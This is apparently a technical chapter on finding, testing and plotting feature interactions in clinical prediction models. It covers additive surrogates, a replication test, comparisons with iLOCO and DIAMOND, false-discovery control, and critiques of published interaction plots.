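A hospital that wants to keep its network can fit an additive model to the network's predictions instead of to patients' outcomes. This surrogate model describes what the network has learned. The target should be the log-odds, so that the sigmoid doesn't create interactions. For two yes-or-no features, an ordinary regression with a product term is enough, and in the example it recovers the 0.7 exactly. For continuous features, a product term can miss interactions of other shapes that a flexible surface could capture.

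Reports on surrogates should state how much of the variance in the network's predictions the surrogate reproduces. Ferrere and colleagues measured this share for neural networks trained on six datasets and found that it was between 88% and 99%. Their surrogates were sums of single-feature terms for three of the networks, and of single-feature and pair terms for the others. The share was highest for a network that predicted diabetes from eight features, whose surrogate included pair terms.

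A surrogate without pair terms can reproduce a high share of the variance and still miss important interactions. In the four-cell example with equally large groups, it reproduces 96%. In the earlier case where each factor affects only 5% of patients, it reproduces 98.7%, but its log-odds are 0.63 too low for patients with both factors, who are at the highest risk. It makes sense to report the share with and without pair terms, and to check the errors in small groups of patients.

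A surrogate can also assign an interaction to the wrong one of two correlated features, such as creatinine and urea. Calculating a few second differences directly from the network is a good check, as long as they don't require inputs that describe implausible patients.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

If an additive model predicts as well as the network, the hospital may not need the network. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two on 430 datasets. Neither was consistently more accurate. But only 25 of the datasets concerned health, and 70% of the networks with a reported depth had a single hidden layer. The review is therefore weak evidence about larger modern networks.

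Recent clinical comparisons mostly show small differences:

- **Diabetes survey.** In *BAM*, Koike (2026) used data on 70,692 people. The AUC was 0.825 for logistic regression, 0.829 for an EBM without pairs and 0.831 for an EBM with pairs.
- **Intensive care after a brain haemorrhage.** *Head-to-head comparison of glucose-to-albumin ratio against five albumin-derived indices* found an AUC of 0.718 for both a neural network and a logistic regression with the same eight features. In patients from outside the original data, logistic regression scored 0.783 and the network 0.759.
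- **Death after hospital admission.** *Survival Modeling Using Deep Learning, Machine Learning, and Statistical Methods* found no significant differences in how well the three kinds of model ranked patients by risk.
- **Cardiovascular disease.** In *Optimizing cardiovascular disease diagnosis through machine learning models integrating oxidized low-density lipoprotein*, XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, had an AUC 0.018 higher than logistic regression (P = 0.0005). It also beat the neural network.

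These results suggest that a hospital should test a simpler model on the same patients before assuming its network is more accurate. They don't show that additive models always match networks, and two of the comparisons used logistic regression instead of a GA²M.

The main argument for replacing a network with an additive model is that an explanation added afterwards may misdescribe the network. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* gives this as a reason for choosing an EBM to support Aboriginal perinatal mental health care. An additive model also makes odd patterns visible, such as the lower predicted pneumonia risk for patients with asthma that Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) examined in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Analysts can then correct a curve directly, which is much harder in a network.

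Others prefer to keep a more complex model and explain it. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* uses XGBoost even though lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, performed comparably. It argues that XGBoost handles nonlinear effects, interactions and missing values, and that SHAP can explain individual predictions. These are good reasons to prefer XGBoost to lasso, but an EBM can do all of this too. The case for keeping a network is stronger when it uses scans or free text, or when interactions among three or more features clearly improve its predictions.

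Koike objects that a visible surface can still be unreadable. EBM and NODE-GAM, a related neural model, often learn surfaces too irregular to check against medical knowledge. By default, an EBM uses up to 64 bins per feature in a pair, so a surface can have 4,096 cells, many of which may contain few patients. Koike's alternative allows each surface only one smooth hill or valley. With 15 surfaces, it had an AUC of 0.824 on the diabetes data, about the same as logistic regression. For bicycle hire, where interactions matter more, its error was 66, compared with 49 for an EBM with pairs and 100 for one without.

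Researchers can also combine the two approaches. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN, a large model pre-trained on artificial tables, to choose the interactions for an EBM. On 79 small datasets, they ranked nine ways of choosing interactions by the accuracy of the resulting EBM. Their method had an average rank of 3.5 for numerical outcomes and 3.1 for classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. It can also choose interactions among three features, which a single heatmap can't show.

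In a separate comparison on numerical outcomes, the EBM with these interactions ranked ahead of XGBoost on average, but TabPFN itself was more accurate than both. Replacing TabPFN with the EBM may therefore reduce accuracy, and a hospital can measure any loss by testing both models on its own patients.

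## Deciding which detected interactions to keep

The dementia network of Shao and colleagues has 29 features, which make 406 pairs, and nearly all of them probably show some interaction, if only from noise. Before keeping a pair, a clinical team should ask three questions, each of which needs a different check:

- **Is the calculation accurate?** Repeating the calculation with different background patients, or with more points on a path, will show this.
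- **Would a retrained network learn the interaction again?** More computation on the same network can't answer this. The team needs a second network, trained on other patients.
- **Is the interaction large enough to matter?** With enough patients, even a trivial interaction is statistically significant, so the team has to choose a minimum size.

A narrow interval around an interaction value often shows only that the calculation is accurate. In Gao and Sun's insurance example, averaging across 179,000 policies made the standard errors tiny, but one of the five strongest interactions was almost zero in a second model.

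### How well the methods rank pairs

Gao and Sun compared ranking methods on twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 cases and 32 repetitions for each. The table shows the share of true pairs that each method placed in its top 15. The strength of a residual table is the root mean square of its cells.

| Method | Model | True pairs in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the residual table | Neural network | 95% |
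| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 94% |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | 67% |
| Strength of the residual table | Boosted trees | 88% |
| SHAP interaction values (TreeSHAP) | Boosted trees | 87% |
| Friedman's H-squared | Boosted trees | 48% |

Only methods that used the same kind of model can be compared fairly, so the table doesn't show that Integrated Hessians is better than TreeSHAP. Gao and Sun chose to rank interactions by the strength of the residual table, but this ranking was only one percentage point ahead of the best alternative for each kind of model.

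The 67% for Neural Interaction Detection is compatible with its earlier average of 0.92 for ranking a true pair above a false one, because a true pair would still rank below 8% of the false pairs on average, or about 30 pairs in the dementia network.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how many pairs to keep. If only three of the 406 pairs were real interactions, a top-15 list would contain at least 12 false positives.

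### Testing whether a second model learns the same pattern

Gao and Sun propose a replication test, called LENS, that decides how long the list should be. It works as follows:

1. Divide the patients at random into three parts: discovery, confirmation and evaluation. Train one network on the discovery part and another, with the same settings, on the confirmation part.
2. For every pair, calculate the residual table of the discovery network and its strength.
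3. Calculate the same table for the confirmation network, using the evaluation patients as background data.
4. Multiply the two tables cell by cell, average the products, and divide by the square of the discovery strength. The result is the replication ratio. It is 1 if the second network reproduces the pattern exactly, about 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and negative if they are opposite.
5. Multiply this ratio by the discovery strength to get the reproduced strength.
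6. Test whether the reproduced strength is above a minimum, and correct for the number of pairs.

The minimum is the largest of three values: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and the strength floor, which is 2% of the standard deviation of the network's predictions.

Suppose the discovery network has the 0.7 interaction between age and creatinine, and the confirmation network has one of 0.5. With equal weight on the four cells, the residuals are 0.175 and 0.125 in size, so the ratio is 0.71 and the reproduced strength is 0.125. If the typical strength is 0.04 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.0 in log-odds, the three values are 0.044, 0.010 and 0.020. The reproduced strength is well above the largest of these, so the pair passes. If the confirmation network had an interaction of −0.2 instead, the reproduced strength would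 be −0.05 and the pair would fail.

The insurance data contain 678,013 French motor policies with nine features, and the models predict the logarithm of the claim rate. The table shows two of the 36 pairs from one random split:

| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by strength | 1 | 5 |
| Discovery strength | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Replication ratio | 0.78 | 0.03 |
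| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Minimum | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Decision | Keep | Reject |

The interaction between car age and brand comes mainly from new cars of one brand. They had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. For car age and region, both models learned a separate correction for new cars in each region, sometimes from only a few hundred cars. The corrections were similar in size, but the models mostly differed in which regions they assigned higher or lower risk. A clinical feature with many categories, such as the admitting ward, could produce the same kind of false pattern.

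Gao and Sun repeated the analysis on five random splits. Eleven pairs passed the test in at least four splits, including every pair that two earlier actuarial studies had reported. Some of these were far from the strongest. The interaction between vehicle power and driver age, for example, ranked about 20th in strength, but the second model reproduced 80% of its pattern on average. With 20,000 policies per model, the test kept about seven pairs, and only two of these were usually among the seven strongest. In every split, adding the pairs that passed the test to an additive model improved its predictions more than adding the same number of the strongest pairs.

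The strength floor is needed because two networks can share faint artefacts of the training method. In a simulation with 50 features and no interactions, the test without a floor kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 possible pairs. The false pairs reproduced a median of 0.16% of the spread of the network's predictions. In a simulation with three real interactions, the true pairs reproduced a median of 24%.

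Comparing the patterns also helps remove false interactions. In the simulation with three real interactions, Gao and Sun tried keeping every pair that was strong enough in both boosted-tree models, whether or not the patterns matched. About half of the pairs kept this way were false, compared with 1% for the full test.

### Testing hundreds of pairs at once

If none of the 406 pairs interacted and a team tested each at the usual 5% level, about 20 would pass by chance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) suggests two ways to reduce this risk when testing many importance values. A team can control the chance of making any false findings, or it can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those that pass.

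Gao and Sun control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which works even when the tests are related. Here they are, because all the pairs share the same two models and the same evaluation patients. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no greater than

0.05k / [P(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/P)]

where P is the number of pairs. The first k pairs pass. With 406 pairs, this limit is about 0.00002 for k = 1 and 0.0002 for k = 10.

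Such low limits make some other tests impractical. An analyst could retrain the model on many simulated datasets without interactions and count how often a pair scores as high as it did in the real data. But with B retrained models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), so keeping three of 406 pairs would take about 18,000 models. The replication test needs only two models, because it calculates its p-values from the variation between evaluation patients.

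Cui and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the outcomes, retrain the network, and record the largest interaction among all pairs. They keep an interaction from the original data only if it exceeds these maximums, which accounts for the number of pairs. But shuffling also removes the main effects, and networks can turn part of a strong, curved main effect into a false interaction. This comparison may therefore be too lenient for clinical data, where main effects are usually strong.

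In Gao and Sun's tests, the significance level made little difference, and the choice of minimum strength had a much larger effect. Changing the significance level from 1% to 20% altered none of the lists from simulated data, because most pairs were far above or below the minimum strength.

### How other selection methods compare

iLOCO, which Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, introduced, measures an interaction by how much prediction error rises when the model has to do without the features. The analyst trains the model with all features, without the first, without the second, and without both. The score is the rise in error without the first, plus the rise without the second, minus the rise without both.

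In the four-cell example, suppose the outcome is the log-odds itself, the four groups are the same size, and the error is the mean squared error. Leaving out age raises the error by 0.486, leaving out creatinine raises it by 0.361, and leaving out both raises it by 0.817. The score is 0.486 + 0.361 − 0.817, which comes to 0.031 using the unrounded values, the same as the mean squared residual in the earlier table.

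One version of iLOCO trains these models on half of the data and measures their errors on the other half. Another trains thousands of small models, each on a random sample of patients and features, and reuses them for every pair. Both give confidence intervals.

DIAMOND, from *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024), adds an artificial copy of every feature, called a knockoff. Knockoffs have the same correlations as the real features but add no information about the outcome. Any interaction that involves a knockoff must be false, so the scores of these interactions show how high a pair can score by chance. The method needs a good model of how all the features vary together, which may be hard to build for hospital records.

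Gao and Sun tested these methods on 20,000 simulated cases with 50 features, running each method 20 times on each simulation. The table shows how often each method returned any pair when there were no interactions, and how accurate its list was when there were three interactions.

| Method | Runs with a false pair, no interactions | False share of the list, three interactions | True pairs found |
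|---|---|---|---|
| Replication test, neural network | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Replication test, boosted trees | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 65% | 14% | 93% |
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 90% | 18% | 93% |
| FAST | 30% | 85% | 100% |
| H-squared with retraining | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| iLOCO, split data | 45% | 98% | 100% |
| iLOCO, many small models | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The split version of iLOCO returned an average of 399 pairs when only three were real. Its score for two irrelevant features depends on differences between four trained models, and these differences are never exactly zero. With thousands of test cases, they become statistically significant.

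Little and colleagues reported much better results, but in their main simulations, with 500 cases and ten features, they measured how often the true pair ranked first, not how many false pairs also passed. Their confidence intervals were also accurate, but those intervals are for the trained models' score, which can differ from zero even when the data contain no interaction.

iLOCO has another use. If two important features are nearly copies of each other, leaving out either does little harm but leaving out both does a lot, so the score is strongly negative. This can help a team find near-copies before it interprets any interactions. It also means that a real interaction between two correlated features could cancel out in the score.

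FAST had a high share of false pairs because Gao and Sun used prediction error on held-out data to choose how many of its pairs to keep. A surface that corrects a poorly fitted main effect lowers this error even if the two features do not interact. False pairs matter less when the aim is only to predict well.

Gao and Sun designed both the replication test and these simulations, so the comparison may favour their method. On ten benchmark functions that DIAMOND's developers had also used, 7–10% of the interactions DIAMOND listed were false, well below its 20% target. DIAMOND found fewer than half of the true interactions that changed predictions by at least 2% of their spread, while the replication test found 91% with boosted trees and all of them with networks. This 2% cut-off matches the minimum strength the replication test requires, but the gap remained with a 1% cut-off, where DIAMOND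 found 38% and the replication test found 76–81%.

### Proxy pairs

Replication does not solve the problem of correlated features. In the earlier simulation, boosted trees learned proxy pairs in 19 of 20 runs, and all of these pairs passed the replication test, because a second model trained on similar patients learns from the same correlations. Gao and Sun argue that the test should report these pairs because they are real interactions in the model. But a doctor could still conclude that the wrong laboratory value matters.

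The neural networks avoided the proxies in 56 of 60 runs, but this partly depended on the strength floor. With 50 features, lowering the floor from 2% to 1% raised the share of false interactions in their lists from 3% to 36%, so the networks had also learned weak proxy interactions. For boosted trees, a 10% floor removed nearly all the proxies, but it also removed 84% of the benchmark interactions above the 2% cut-off. DIAMOND did no better, missing the true pair in 45–80% of runs.

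The problem also affects methods that don't use neural networks. *A systematic comparison of statistical methods to detect interactions in exposome-health associations* simulated the effects of environmental exposures on health. With every method, more than 40% of the selected exposures were wrong. For the better methods, the wrong exposures tended to be highly correlated with a true one.

It therefore makes sense to group near-copies and report one finding for each group. If the age-creatinine and age-urea interactions both pass the test, the team could report an interaction between age and markers of kidney function. It could then retrain the network twice, leaving out only urea the first time and only creatinine the second. If the interaction appears with whichever marker remains and predictions are equally accurate, the team can't tell from the data which marker is responsible.

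### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Two networks can predict equally well and still contain different interactions, a problem called model multiplicity. Li, Wang and colleagues study this in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (2023), where a Rashomon set is a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy. In one simulation, they trained a network on an outcome with known interactions. The network was accurate, but its interaction scores ranked a true pair above a false one only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

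They then measured how far interactions could vary among models that predict whether defendants reoffend, using records of 7,214 people in Florida. Their score is the rise in error from shuffling two features together, minus the rises from shuffling each alone. They created new models by rescaling the inputs to a trained network, with a tolerance of 0.05 for the increase in prediction error. For comparison, they also retrained the network from different random starting weights:

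| Pair | Range after rescaling inputs | Range after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Age and race | −0.0009 to 0.0021 | −0.000008 to 0.000006 |
| Age and prior offences | −0.0012 to 0.0020 | −0.000010 to 0.000012 |
| Age and current charge | −0.0026 to 0.0027 | −0.000012 to 0.000016 |

All the ranges include zero, so even the sign of these interactions is uncertain. The wide ranges cover the scores possible at similar accuracy, and the narrow ones cover the scores that ordinary retraining produced. But the tolerance of 0.05 is almost 20 times the largest score in the table, so a model could lose or reverse any of these interactions and still count as equally accurate. The narrow ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because the retraining changed only the starting weights and not the people in the training data.

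Studying many models does not guarantee that any of them is right. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* says the approach rests on the hope that some of the models reflect the process that generated the data. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, presents a more recent method that looks for a small set of accurate models whose explanations differ, which would be easier for a team to examine.

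Multiplicity also affects patients. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally valid medical models can make conflicting predictions for the same patient. Combining several models and giving no prediction when they disagreed reduced the problem. If a hospital combines networks by averaging their log-odds, the combined model's second difference is the average of the individual networks' second differences. The team can report this average along with the range across networks.

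The replication test addresses only part of this problem, because both its models come from the same training method. A pair could pass the test with one kind of network and be absent from another that predicts just as well. Gao and Sun suggest confirming pairs with a different kind of model, but they have not tested this.

### Why applying one model to new patients is not a replication

Researchers sometimes apply a trained model to patients from another hospital and find similar interactions. This is not replication, because the model is the same. The network from the four-cell example would still give an interaction of 0.7 at a hospital in another city, even if age and creatinine did not interact in that city's deaths.

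Bi, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry*, used data from ENIGMA-Sleep, an international research group, to predict scores on memory and attention tests. They trained their models on 845 people in Greifswald, Germany, using AutoGluon, which automatically combines many kinds of model. They then calculated Shapley interactions with the shapiq library and grouped the participants by which features drove the predictions of their scores.

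Next, they applied the same models to participants in San Diego, Liège and Stockholm, keeping the Greifswald background data. In the subgroups that reappeared, the interactions were broadly similar to those in Greifswald. We would expect this whether or not the interactions were real, because with the same model and background data, two people with identical features get identical interaction values wherever they live. The rules for assigning people to subgroups also selected people with similar features, and the interaction calculation never used participants' actual test scores.

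The study tested whether the predictions worked elsewhere. With demographic and sleep data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual attention-test scores was 0.43 in Greifswald, 0.39 in Liège and 0.10 in San Diego. But models without the sleep data did about as well, and the interactions were generally weaker than the main effects. Accurate predictions in a new city are therefore weak evidence for interactions involving sleep. Bi and colleagues warn that the subgroups are patterns in the model's decisions and not biological types.

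A better test would be to train a separate model on data from another city and compare its residual tables with those from Greifswald. Rotterdam contributed 700 participants with attention scores, but even that may be too few to confirm weak interactions.

### A procedure for a clinical team

The following procedure combines the replication test with checks for its main weaknesses:

1. **Compare the network with an additive model** on held-out patients. If the network is no more accurate, expect few reliable interactions.
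2. **Group near-copies** such as urea and creatinine, and choose the smallest interaction that would matter clinically.
3. **Run the replication test** on all pairs, including those that seem medically implausible. Fix the minimum strength before training the confirmation network.
4. **Repeat the test with about five random splits** and report how often each pair passes. The formal error guarantee applies to each split separately, not to the combined list.
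5. **Merge proxy pairs** into one finding for each group of correlated features.
6. **Check the network in clinical use.** The test uses two new networks, so the team still has to confirm that the hospital's own network has the interaction, with the same sign and a similar size.

The test needs a lot of data because each network trains on only a third of the available patients. The table shows how many pairs passed on average in the real datasets of Gao and Sun:

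| Data | Records used to train each model | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Motor insurance | 20,000 | 6.6 of 36 |
| Motor insurance | 50,000 | 9.0 of 36 |
| Motor insurance | about 180,000 | 12.0 of 36 |
| Credit applications | about 2,800 | 2.0 of 253 |
| Credit cards | 8,000 | 5.2 of 253 |

In the insurance data, using more records mostly added pairs to the list, and 73% of the pairs that passed with 20,000 policies also passed with the full data. The two credit lists changed greatly between splits. The original models for the credit data were no better than additive ones, so these lists may be short because the data lack strong interactions, as well as because there are too few records.

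Hospitals can't use these numbers as minimum sample sizes, because the number of patients with both risk factors may matter more than the total. Suppose each training part has 20,000 patients, of whom 5% are over 75 and, independently, 5% have raised creatinine. Only about 50 patients have both, and at a risk of 0.378 about 19 of them die. A dataset the size of the Cleveland one, with 298 patients, would leave about 100 in each part, so any interactions found in it are better treated as suggestions for further study. The evaluation part can be smaller than the other two. In simulations of the test itself, the false discovery rate stayed below 1% with as few as 128 evaluation cases.

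The 2% floor was a good compromise in the simulations. With a 1% floor, the test returned a false pair in 33% of boosted-tree runs and 45% of network runs when there were no interactions. With a 5% floor, it found only 64% of the larger benchmark interactions with boosted trees and 70% with networks.

However, the default settings can hide interactions between rare conditions, because the test weights each category by how common it is. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.0 in log-odds and the second network reproduces the interaction perfectly, the 2% floor corresponds to these second differences for two yes-or-no features:

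| Share of patients with each factor | Smallest second difference above the floor | Equivalent change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 1.08 times |
| 5% | 0.42 | 1.5 times |
| 2% | 1.02 | 2.8 times |

The 0.7 interaction between age and creatinine, which doubles the odds, would therefore fall below the floor if each factor affected only 2% of patients. A team that treats such patients can give all categories equal weight or set a lower floor for pairs it has chosen in advance. Neither change makes up for a lack of patients with both factors, so the team should also report how many patients had both in each training set.

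## Drawing the interactions

A list of the pairs that passed a replication test gives the strength of each interaction, but the team has to plot an interaction to see its shape. It usually makes sense to show all the pairs in one plot first and then draw the strongest few in detail.

### Plots of all pairs at once

In an interaction matrix, the same features run along both axes. Each diagonal cell shows one feature's main effect or importance, and every other cell shows the interaction between two features. Darker colours mean larger values. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) presents an R package that draws these matrices, with an interaction score based on the numerator of Friedman's H-squared. The package also reorders the features to put the important and strongly interacting ones at the top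 left, because the dark cells could otherwise be anywhere in the grid.

A dark cell doesn't show whether two features strengthen or weaken each other, or at which values, and it may not reflect a real interaction. In a random forest that predicted enrolment at 777 US colleges, the darkest cells paired up three highly correlated features: the numbers of full-time undergraduates, applications received and applications accepted. After plotting these pairs in detail, Inglis and colleagues concluded that the high scores were probably spurious. A nearest-neighbour model of the same data had many more moderately dark cells than the forest, but its squared error on test data was over three times as large.

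A network graph shows the same scores with a circle for each feature and a line, or edge, between features that interact. Larger circles mean more important features and thicker edges mean stronger interactions. Strong pairs are easier to find than in a matrix, where their cells may be far apart. But a model with 29 features has 406 possible edges, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off score and leave out the edges below it. For a boosted-tree model of cervical cancer risk, Inglis and colleagues chose 0.08 after looking at a histogram of the scores, which left eight interactions. A missing edge therefore means only that the score is below the cut-off. And if edges connect age to creatinine and creatinine to frailty, age and frailty don't necessarily interact.

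### Edges that show correlation

Readers of a network graph need to know how the analyst calculated its edges. In *Explainable Machine Learning Reveals Pattern-Specific Drivers of Depression*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2026) predicted depressive symptoms from survey data on 14,981 middle-aged and older people in China. They chose a Gaussian process classifier, a flexible model that can learn interactions, for people with at least two chronic conditions, and a generalized additive model for people with one or none.

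Their software provided SHAP interaction values only for tree models. For the other two, Zhao and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each pair of features' ordinary SHAP values across all participants. They drew an edge wherever the absolute correlation was above 0.1 and called these edges synergistic interactions. In the first group, the strongest edge (0.58) joined difficulty with basic daily activities, such as dressing, to difficulty with more complex ones, such as shopping. The next strongest (0.48) joined gender and drinking.

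The same two edges appeared in the second group, at 0.48 and 0.44. But an additive model has no interactions unless the analyst adds pair terms, and Zhao and colleagues do not mention adding any. Without them, a feature's SHAP value in log-odds depends only on that feature, so two features' SHAP values can be correlated only because the features themselves are. For example, people who struggle to dress often struggle to shop too, and men and women differ in how much they drink.

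The age and creatinine example shows how badly this measure can mislead. The first row of the table uses the hospital described earlier, where a third of patients are over 75 and creatinine is raised in 40% of them and 10% of younger patients. The other rows use four groups of equal size, so age and creatinine are uncorrelated.

| Network | Patients | Interaction | Rank correlation of SHAP values |
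|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Correlated features | 0 | 0.35 |
| Additive | Uncorrelated features | 0 | 0 |
| With interaction | Uncorrelated features | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| With weak interaction | Uncorrelated features | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The thickest edge belongs to a network with no interaction. The last two rows are equal because a rank correlation uses only the order of the values, which is the same for both interactions.

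Zhao and colleagues checked for multicollinearity using variance inflation factors with a limit of 5. This check detects features that can be predicted almost exactly from the others. A correlation of 0.48 between two features gives a factor of only 1.3 on its own, so the check would not prevent these edges.

The mistake could affect care, because the study suggests aiming pain treatment at a "synergy" between shoulder and knee pain in people with digestive and joint disease, based on an edge of 0.46. If that edge is also a correlation, it may show only that people with pain in one joint often have pain in another. The researchers could have calculated second differences or estimated Shapley interactions for both models, since neither method requires a tree model.

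### One interaction as two lines and as two heatmaps

The simplest detailed plot shows one feature's partial dependence curve at two or three values of the other feature. To draw each curve, the analyst sets the second feature to one of these values in all the background patients and calculates the partial dependence of the first.

In the four-cell example, the horizontal axis goes from normal to raised creatinine, and the vertical axis shows the log-odds of death. The line for younger patients rises from −3.0 to −2.2, and the line for older patients rises from −2.0 to −0.5. The gap between them grows from 1.0 to 1.7, and this increase of 0.7 is the interaction. Without an interaction, the lines would be parallel. Putting age on the horizontal axis and drawing a line for each creatinine level gives the same 0.7.

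For continuous features, the values at which curves are drawn affect which interactions the plot shows. Curves at the 25th and 75th percentiles of creatinine would miss an interaction that occurs only at very high levels. Curves at extreme values might show it, but they may rely on combinations of feature values that few patients have.

A heatmap of the joint surface puts one feature on each axis and uses colour to show the average prediction. A heatmap of the residual table has the same axes, but its colour shows what remains after subtracting the main effects. The table compares the two heatmaps for the example. The joint surface is coloured from pale to dark, while positive residuals are red and negative ones are blue.

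| Patients | Joint surface | Colour | Residual | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | −3.0 | Palest | +0.175 | Red |
| Raised creatinine only | −2.2 | Light | −0.175 | Blue |
| Age over 75 only | −2.0 | Slightly darker | −0.175 | Blue |
| Both factors | −0.5 | Darkest | +0.175 | Red |

On the joint surface, risk appears to rise steadily towards one corner. The surface shows clearly who is at high risk, but the interaction is hard to see. If the network were additive, the last cell would be −1.2 and would still be the darkest. Only the two middle cells would change colour, from about a third of the way along the scale to about halfway.

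The residual table makes the interaction obvious, since an additive network would leave every cell white. But it colors the lowest-risk and highest-risk patients the same red, so a reader could easily think both groups are at high risk. Showing the two heatmaps side by side, with the numbers printed in the cells, avoids both problems.

Contour lines on a joint surface join points with equal predictions. Diagonal contours show that both features affect the prediction, but they don't show an interaction, because two rising straight-line effects that add up also produce them. In *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026) misread diagonal contours for exercise angina and ST slope, an electrocardiogram measurement, as evidence that the two features exacerbate each other. Exercise angina is also a yes-or-no feature, so most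 of each contour runs through values that no patient can have.

The study also treats bends in single-feature curves as signs of interaction, although a feature's main effect can bend the curve on its own. A reader can check for an interaction by comparing two columns of the surface. If the two features don't interact, the difference between the columns is the same in every row.

A joint surface can also hide an interaction that the overview plot shows. In the cervical cancer model, the number of sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners had a moderate interaction score, but Inglis and colleagues saw a flat surface and no evidence of interaction. The score may have been wrong, because they calculated it from only 30 randomly selected women. Or the colour scale, which all their surfaces shared, may have been too wide to show a small interaction. A residual table with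 its own scale would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Individual patients' curves

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which show one curve per patient. Each curve plots the prediction against one feature while the patient's other values stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. If the feature has no interactions, the curves are parallel.

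ICE plots can reveal interactions that cancel out in the average. In the earlier example, the interaction between age and creatinine is +0.7 in women and −0.7 in men, so the average lines for the two age groups are parallel if half the patients are women. An ICE plot coloured by age shows the older patients' curves splitting into two bundles. Raised creatinine adds 1.5 to the log-odds of older women and 0.1 to those of older men, compared with 0.8 for younger patients.

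Patients start at different risks, which can make differences in slope hard to see. Analysts therefore often subtract each curve's starting value so that all the curves begin at zero. The usual starting point is the lowest observed value of the feature (*midr*, 2025).

Goldstein and colleagues applied this to a trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The average predicted difference between the treatments was about zero, but for individual patients it ranged from −3 to +3 points on a depression scale, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried patients.

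In *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on data from 69,081 hospital patients to predict acute kidney injury within seven days. Here too, the individual curves differed widely between patients, and the average curves hid these differences.

ICE plots show that a feature interacts with others, but not which ones. Colouring the curves by a second feature can test only one candidate at a time. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, also warns that too many curves become unreadable and that differences between them can come from noise or overfitting. Inglis and colleagues limit the number of curves to 30 by default, which keeps the plot readable but could leave out every patient in a rare group.

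### SHAP dependence plots

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per patient, with a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If two patients have the same age but different SHAP values for age, the model has probably combined age with another feature. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved that this vertical scatter disappears in boosted trees when a feature has no interactions. The dots then match the partial dependence curve except for a shift up or down.

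Colouring the dots by a second feature helps to identify the cause of the scatter. In the four-cell example, with four equal groups as the background data, the SHAP values for age are:

| | Creatinine normal | Creatinine raised |
|---|---|---|
| Age 75 or under | −0.59 | −0.76 |
| Age over 75 | +0.59 | +0.76 |

The dots for raised creatinine are 0.175 lower than the others among younger patients and 0.175 higher among older ones. This difference of 0.35 is half of the interaction. The other half appears in the plot for creatinine, so a reader who measured the interaction from one plot would underestimate it.

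When a feature interacts with several others, colouring the points by one of them can't explain all the scatter. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that complex interactions can make a clear colour trend hard to find in SHAP dependence plots. Plotting the SHAP interaction value of one pair on the vertical axis solves much of this problem, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* does for blood pressure and age. For a neural network, some scatter can also come from estimating the SHAP values with too few samples.

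Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators*, used a SHAP interaction matrix and dependence plots to show interactions in a random forest that predicts sepsis in children from 12 features. The dependence plots cover five pairs, including C-reactive protein with procalcitonin, two blood markers of inflammation and infection. In the caption, the researchers describe the plots as showing joint contributions "within the fitted model", and in the discussion they call the patterns hypotheses, not evidence of biological mechanisms.

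This wording is much safer than "synergistic interactions", and these plots at least use actual interaction values. But the text mostly reports that the joint contributions varied, not whether a high value of one marker strengthened or weakened the other's contribution. The patterns also may not be stable. The forest's AUC was close to 1.000 on the 432 children in the training data (113 with sepsis) but 0.887 on children from a second hospital, so some of the patterns could be noise that the forest had memorised. Logistic regression with the same features reached 0.867 at the second hospital, so any interactions probably added little to the predictions.

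### Log-odds or probability

The sigmoid can make lines on a probability axis spread apart even when a network is additive. The same happens in ICE plots, and in SHAP dependence plots if the SHAP values are in probabilities. For example, Nahar and colleagues' SHAP values add up to a predicted probability, so the scale could cause some of the scatter in their plots.

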